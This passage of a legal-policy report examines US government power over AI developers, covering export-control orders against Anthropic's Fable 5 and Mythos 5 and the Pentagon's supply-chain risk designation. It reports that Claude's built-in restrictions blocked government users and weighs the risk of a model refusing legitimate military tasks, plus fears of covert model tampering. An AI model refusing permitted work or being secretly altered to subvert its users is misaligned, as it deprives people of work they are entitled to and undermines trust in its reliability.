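A refusal that brought no penalty would be the best evidence against de facto licensing. If a developer launched a model despite a request to wait, and over the next year received no order, lost no government contracts and had no unusual trouble with its next review, other companies would lower their estimates of p. One such case might only mean that officials were busy or lacked a legal route that month, so several would be more convincing. The nearest public example suggests the opposite. Anthropic left Fable 5 running after officials asked for its withdrawal, and the order arrived that afternoon. As long as every other company complies, nobody will learn what would happen to a company that refused now.

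Another test would come if a court or Congress ruled out using export controls in this way. If developers still held models back whenever officials asked, fear of another such order could not be the reason. Britain already offers a rough comparison. Its institute got early access to many models without any power to demand it, which supports the cooperative explanation for testing. But when the White House wanted British testers to wait, Anthropic sided with the US government, which could issue an order. It might have done so anyway, since it is an American company.

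Records of the GPT-5.6 talks would help more quickly. If officials approved every customer OpenAI proposed, their control over the list may have been mostly a formality. If they removed names and OpenAI dropped those customers against its wishes, the company was acting as though it needed a licence. Notes of Lutnick's call could show whether he mentioned a consequence, which would also matter to a court deciding whether the call was persuasion or coercion. The senators asked how the administration records such informal demands, and whether its record-keeping complies with freedom of information and federal records law.

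## Which US laws can compel an AI company

Congress has never passed a law specifically to let officials order an AI company to delay or withdraw a model, so officials have to rely on older statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict what American companies send to foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from companies and require them to fill its orders before those of other customers. None of these laws directly lets officials keep a model from Americans, although the June order had that effect.

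| | Export controls | Emergency economic powers | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A risk from sending technology to foreigners | A foreign threat and a declared national emergency | A national defence need |
| Who signs? | The Commerce Department | The president, and then usually the Treasury | The president, or an agency acting for the president |
| What must officials show? | Under the rule used in June, an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to certain countries' military intelligence | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | That the order or information serves national defence |
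| How fast does it act? | Immediately, by letter to one company | Immediately, once the president has signed | Usually days for a priority order, longer for reports |
| Maximum criminal penalty | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $10,000 and one year in prison |
| Can a court review it? | Only narrowly | Yes, though judges often defer on national security | Yes |

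### The legal basis of the June letter

An "is informed" letter lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security require one company to get a licence without writing a rule for everyone. The bureau has fairly often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, under a power that covers work on weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that officials keep the letters private and often follow them with public restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader, since it covered every country and applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

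The letter could go out within hours partly because one department can issue it alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). But if a company applies for a licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. The government can therefore impose the requirement more easily than a company can get a licence under it. Kessler also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the bureau had done that analysis, he said assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre.

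A company that violates export controls can face a civil penalty for each violation of up to $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If officials counted each foreign user as a separate violation, the penalty for a thousand users could reach $300 million. Wilful violations can also bring criminal penalties, and the Commerce Department can take away a company's right to export anything. These powers do not lapse automatically, because the Export Control Reform Act, unlike earlier export laws, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

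Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a clause on new technologies that allows "interim controls", "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That describes an "is informed" letter almost exactly. However, the text on FindLaw limits the clause to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires a process that includes a public comment period. There is no public sign that Commerce followed this process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether it had, and how it could lawfully have skipped the process (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, 2026).

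As written, the interim controls clause seems to cover the gap between identifying a technology and publishing permanent rules for it, so Commerce would still have to identify the technology first, even if it argued that interim controls exist because the full process is slow. In 2018, the department asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. If naming such a broad category counted as identifying a technology, officials could use the clause against almost any AI product.

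The other ground was the military-intelligence rule, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. It covers military intelligence users from Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a few countries under stricter US restrictions, such as Iran. The bureau can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of those exports reaching such users. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give a finding of that risk some factual basis. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Most foreigners also have no connection with the listed countries.

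The best defence of the letter's breadth is that spies use intermediaries. A Chinese intelligence officer could work through a company in Canada, and Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were. When Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, he wrote, according to Axios, that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", which fits this reasoning. But an intermediary could just as easily be an American company, and the letter did not require a licence for Americans.

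### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Even a well-founded letter can require a licence only for something that counts as an export. Suppose someone in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's servers in the United States work out an answer, and the text travels back to Canada. To require a licence for this, the government needs roughly the following argument:

1. The model is technology or software that export law covers.
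2. Answering a foreign person's question either releases the model to that person or sends them an answer that is itself controlled technology.
3. The danger justifies restricting every foreign person, including those with harmless questions.

The model's weights fit the law best. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the weights are the actual technology, since anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy. The export lawyer Loveless, setting out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), points out that export controls have always reached intangible technology. The Biden administration set a recent precedent in January 2025 by issuing a rule covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence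 Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. Commerce did not necessarily need that rule in June, because the military-intelligence rule can reach items not on the department's control list.

However, Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, such as a weapon or a chip, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

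The claim that remote use releases the model is weaker still. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user sees neither them nor the model's design. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026 and that companies had relied on them widely.

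Commerce's strongest reply rests on *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If a developer can use enough answers to reproduce much of what a model does, access to the model starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

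The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, much as a rival can learn from a model's answers. Yet the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13, covers source code and expressly excludes object code. This is a good argument about foreigners inside the United States. It applies less clearly to users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export, although a user in Toronto does not receive the model's object code either.

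Distillation also fits the order's scope badly. Copying a model this way takes a great many questions, so the risk would justify limits on heavy or suspicious users much more easily than a ban that covers a Canadian asking a single question. Distillation also produces a different model with its own weights.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another legal theory that avoids the problem of release. If Mythos 5 writes a working attack program for a foreign user, the user clearly receives it. The answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use something that export law already covers, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. This theory would apply even if the weights stayed in the United States.

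The theory could support an order to stop giving foreigners particular kinds of hacking help. It is a weaker basis for the June letter, which did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they would help someone build. Most answers are also nothing like controlled technology. As Rozenshtein acknowledges, Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The company and the government disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

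Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests officials could use to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to control. They could ask whether it gives an adversary anything it cannot already get elsewhere, or they could control any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic relied on the first test when it said other public models could find the same flaws. Hoefer thinks the second deserves more credit than its critics give it, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The second test would also cover nearly every frontier model, and Commerce has not published a standard that tells developers which test it uses.

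The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the weights, and weakest for ordinary users abroad. But Rozenshtein warns that barring those employees could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States do not count as foreign persons. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but also thought it "far from clear" that remote use was an export. That doubt brings Rozenshtein's view closer to that of the Harvard Law Review essay, written after the letter came out, which calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

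If the government's broad reading is right, Anthropic's customers would also face legal risk. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that an American company could be making a deemed export if its own software passes a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. The employee might not know which model answered.

### Published software and the cloud gap

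Export rules also contain an exception for published software and technology (15 C.F.R. § 734.7). The Harvard Law Review essay considers it plausible that this exception covers Fable 5, since hundreds of millions of people could use the model. But Anthropic would struggle to combine this with its best argument, that users never receive the model, because it is hard to say that the company has published a model to people who never received it.

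The exception suits companies that publish their weights for anyone to download. Export controls may therefore be least useful against open-weight models.

Commerce had a more orderly option for closed models. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could have used 0Y521, a holding category on its control list for technologies not yet classified, and published the technical features that worried it. Other developers could then have checked whether their own models were affected.

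The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has been considering, would settle part of the argument about remote use by letting Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version a month earlier, saying that the existing act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Sen. Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still going through Congress on 30 July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

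The bill is some evidence against the government's position, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that Commerce already had, but it isn't conclusive. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips through the cloud, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 does not determine what Congress meant in 2018. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would have to show that the model was a controlled item and that a worldwide restriction was justified.

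### Emergency economic powers

The president could avoid the argument about exports by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers many kinds of transaction involving foreigners. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, issued under the act, already restrict some cloud services. To use the act, the president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, or rely on an emergency already in force.

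One candidate is Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a poor fit because it targets imports and because agencies have to decide which countries or persons are adversaries. A president could avoid these problems by declaring a new emergency, which requires only a signature.

The Berman Amendment would be harder to get round. It stops the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because of this exemption. A chatbot's answers are mostly text, so an AI company could argue that they are exempt too. That argument would be more convincing for an essay than for a working attack program, which is also a tool.

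Export controls have the same problem, because another clause of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4813(b), bars officials from using that act to restrict exports that the exemption protects. Officials can still apply export controls to a single company more quickly, because the emergency powers have no direct counterpart to the "is informed" letter.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and its product depended on Fable 5. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek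 an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic, which was negotiating with the administration, did not join the case.

In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

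The claim that Commerce had exceeded its export powers was probably the most promising, given the doubts about remote access. Legion would have had trouble arguing that officials had acted arbitrarily or explained themselves badly, because most export-control decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. A court can still stop officials who act outside their legal powers, but judges usually want a clear violation, and a doubtful reading of the statute may not be enough. Legion could also have invoked the exemption for informational materials, which limits export controls as well as the emergency powers act, on which Lutnick had not relied. But it would have had to show that the exemption protects a working model as well as the text the model produces.

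Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped its case before any judge ruled on it, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Courts generally stop hearing a dispute once the problem has gone away. They make an exception for short-lived problems that are likely to happen to the same party again, but Legion would have had to show that it expected another shutdown.

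It might have had some evidence of a threat. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that his letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Legion's lawyers wrote that analysis and had an interest in making the threat look serious, but Kessler's testimony at the July hearing supports them. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. That path is officially voluntary, but an official who mentions a penalty for leaving it is doing more than making a request, even though no court has decided whether the penalty is lawful.

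### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and has to renew most of it periodically. The act has been more useful for getting information about AI than for stopping a release. In October 2023, President Biden used it to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their red-teaming results, but they did not need permission to train or release a model.

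The Commerce Department proposed turning this into a regular quarterly duty in 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. A president could bring the reporting back without waiting for Congress, as long as the act was in force. Officials would first have to define the purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no government agency already had adequate data. A developer that voluntarily gives its test results to CAISI could therefore argue that the government already has adequate data.

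The act also lets the government require companies to fill defence orders before any others. If a developer were short of computing power, such an order could delay a public launch by using up capacity, but would not prohibit it. Companies that obey are protected from claims that they broke other contracts as a result. They may also reject orders for things they do not supply, so it is doubtful that officials could use the act to demand a model without its safeguards if the company had never offered such a version.

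## The Pentagon's route: from contract terms to a blacklist

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions on military use. He did not use the Act, and instead issued a *supply-chain risk designation*, a formal finding that bars a supplier from some or all US defence work. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was acting as a customer that wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits.

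### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

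In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

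The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, spokesman Sean Parnell calls mass surveillance of Americans illegal and says the department does not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The argument was therefore mostly about who would set the limits. A contractual ban barely restricts the Pentagon if the law already forbids the same thing, but where the law allows a use, a private company would be setting a limit that Congress had not.

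Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

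### Three days' notice

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act instead. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using and the second that the government needs it.

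Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation in a post on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

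The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. His letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memo giving the department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Lin dates the memo to 5 March, while the appeals court dates it to 6 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received such a designation before.

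Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had refused despite an explicit threat, and a company that cared only about money probably would have given in.

### How it reaches other companies

Hegseth used two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers a wider range of information technology. Under either law, Hegseth had to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

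The exclusion also applies to subcontractors, because Claude could otherwise reach the Pentagon inside another company's product. If a defence company is building a command system that uses Claude, the Pentagon can require the company to use something else. The March memo told officials to write the ban into all current and future defence contracts.

A designation does not stop a defence company from using Claude outside its Pentagon contracts. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of those contracts. Government lawyers largely agreed about the § 3252 designation. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work or for other agencies,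 and could even use it to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

Hegseth's post went much further, since it would have made companies choose between working with the military and working with Anthropic, even if the two kinds of work were unrelated. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this. But more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures, and one partner had switched to a rival model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the post without any statute by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it.

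### Two courts, opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on 26 March while the case continued. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. In April, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the § 4713 designation, which therefore remained in force.

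On 3 June, Hegseth declined to reconsider Anthropic's supply chain risk designation. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained it should have heard about the decision sooner.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

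| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 designation |
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why did officials act? | Largely because Anthropic criticised them in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
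| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes, because officials showed no urgency | No, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, so it did not cover a company openly insisting on a contract term. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with this reading but thought the 2018 law was broader. Its majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without hostile intent, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes the ruling. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, which may deny the military part of Claude's function, even if the company's intentions are good.

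Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deliberate and deceptive subversion, because in the statute it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She wrote that on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to count as manipulating its product. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose. The phrase "any person" brings American companies within the law, but Congress could have wanted to cover domestic sabotage without covering ordinary licence terms.

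The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the statutes don't explain that disagreement. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for what it says. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's campaigning was protected speech but found that it had not caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who notes that the Pentagon hired Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and the Pentagon acted only after he had refused the contract term. Henderson did not reach the free speech question, because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

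Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, since Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The Pentagon's lawyers undermined their own case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract's terms, which implied that signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

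The timing does not show whether the government acted over the contract or to punish speech, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. Hegseth had tied his threat two days earlier to the contract term alone, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But a dispute over military contracts does not explain why Trump also barred Claude from civilian agencies, a ban the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing. The Pentagon could have acted mainly over the contract even if the wider measures were punishment for speech.

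### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic told Lin that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself. To update it, the Pentagon has to replace it with a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

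The D.C. Circuit found the fallback argument sufficient because the Pentagon will need newer models and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users more than once. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

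At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a good reason to test models carefully but not to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Only the company's attitude was different, and Lin did not think distrust of a difficult supplier was enough for a designation.

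She also thought an earlier hearing could have cleared up the misunderstanding about how Claude works. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the full determination only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The D.C. Circuit considered any such error harmless, since Anthropic was able to respond afterwards and Hegseth still said no. His refusal is weak evidence that an earlier hearing would not have helped, because by June he had publicly called his decision final and spent three months defending it. The 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude also weaken its claim of urgency, although replacing software in many systems takes time even when the software is dangerous.

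On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law, although it lost under the older one.

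### A buyer's choice, or a punishment

The government's best argument is that a military must be able to rely on its tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be sure the model will work when they need it. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thinks Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. Ending only Anthropic's own contract would have left Claude inside other companies' products, and checking every use by every contractor would have been slow. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break".

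Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have made that break without calling the company a threat. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose one. Ordinary procurement rules can also keep an excluded company out of many subcontracts. After Hegseth's post, Anthropic warned of "a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government". Henderson similarly argued that whichever company replaces Anthropic will know that refusing the Pentagon's terms could bring the same designation.

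The buyer's argument justifies ending the contract, and probably keeping Claude out of military systems that other companies build, but not a ban at civilian agencies or a boycott by every defence contractor. Other officials also treated Anthropic as a useful partner. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model by April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

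### Pressure to loosen a limit

In February the Pentagon blacklisted the company behind Fable 5 because its restrictions were too strict, and in June the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline because officials thought its safeguards were too weak. An official who can punish a company for refusing a request can use that power to demand more caution or less.

The Pentagon sanctioned Anthropic even though the company had broken no rule and had only declined to change its terms. The escalation looked orderly at first, with months of talks followed by a warning and then the sanction. Three days' notice was short, but it was far more than Anthropic got in June.

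It is harder to say whether dropping the two limits would have made anyone less safe. The restriction on autonomous weapons could prevent deaths if Claude is as unreliable in them as Anthropic believes, but a model that refuses a legitimate task during a battle could cause deaths. The courts decided whether Hegseth had acted lawfully, and neither tested how Claude performs in a weapon.

Anthropic kept its limits, but they did not bind the military's other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. He had an obvious interest in criticizing a rival, but if he was right, the Pentagon had replaced a supplier that insisted on two firm limits with one that accepted weaker limits.

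## When government pressure is unlawful coercion

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic openly and then issued a formal decision, which two courts could review. Officials who only ask for something usually issue no formal decision, so a company or customer who objects has to argue that the request was really a threat. In US law that argument rests mainly on the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) says that courts must draw "fine lines" between persuading a company to stop carrying someone's speech, which is allowed, and coercing it to do so. Courts have drawn those lines in disputes over paperbacks, classified ads, gun insurance and social media posts about the pandemic, but not yet in a dispute over the release of an AI model.

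### From paperbacks to gun insurance

In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission "to encourage morality in youth". According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *American Constitutionalism*, it could mostly investigate and publicise, not regulate. The commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for under-18s. Its notices asked for "cooperation", but added that local police had the lists and that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to check what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped circulating the books, and four publishers sued.

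In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island commission's "system of informal censorship". The commission had no power to ban books, but a distributor reasonably understood its notices as threats. The publishers had no hearing before the commission listed their books, and no way to get a judge to review the decision. Police visits to the distributor made the threat easy to recognise, so the case did not settle how subtle a threat can be and still be unlawful.

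Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down Backpage, a classified-ads website with an "adult" section. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost, so in June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard to "request" that they "cease and desist" from letting customers pay for ads on sites like Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact person within a week. Both companies cut off Backpage within days.

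In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015), Judge Posner held for a federal appeals court that Sheriff Dart had violated the First Amendment by threatening card companies. Dart could not regulate or prosecute the companies himself, but he could urge other agencies to do so. Posner added that a court can stop such a threat even if it turns out to be empty. Visa swore that it had never felt threatened, but Posner largely discounted this because he would expect an executive to say so. One Visa employee had privately written that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail".

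The card companies also had little reason to resist. Backpage took in $135 million in 2014, while Visa and Mastercard together had net revenue of more than $22 billion, so losing Backpage's business cost them almost nothing. Few plaintiffs will have evidence as good as Backpage's, which included a memo from Dart's staff suggesting "reminders" to the card companies of their own potential liability. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

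Maria Vullo had much more power than Dart because she ran the New York department that regulates insurers. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and listed technical violations unrelated to the NRA. She said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. Vullo later sent insurers letters about the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

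In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim go ahead. It treated the offer to overlook violations as no different from a threat to prosecute them. The NRA's insurance programmes had broken New York law, and three insurance businesses had admitted violations and paid fines totalling $13.3 million, but this did not help Vullo. She could enforce insurance law, but not to punish the NRA for promoting guns.

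The justices had to assume that the NRA's account was true, so they did not decide whether Vullo had done this. The NRA won on an important principle, but it received no money because the appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity. This immunity protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear when they acted.

### The factors courts weigh

Several appeals courts use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion, and the justices endorsed them in *Vullo* as a guide:

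- **Wording and tone.** A demand with a deadline looks more coercive than an invitation to talk.
- **Regulatory power.** People find it harder to ignore an official who can investigate, fine or license them, though an official without such power can still coerce.
- **The target's reaction.** Courts ask whether the company felt threatened and what it did next.
- **Mention of consequences.** The official may hint at a penalty without naming one. The appeals court in the NRA's case called this perhaps the most important factor.

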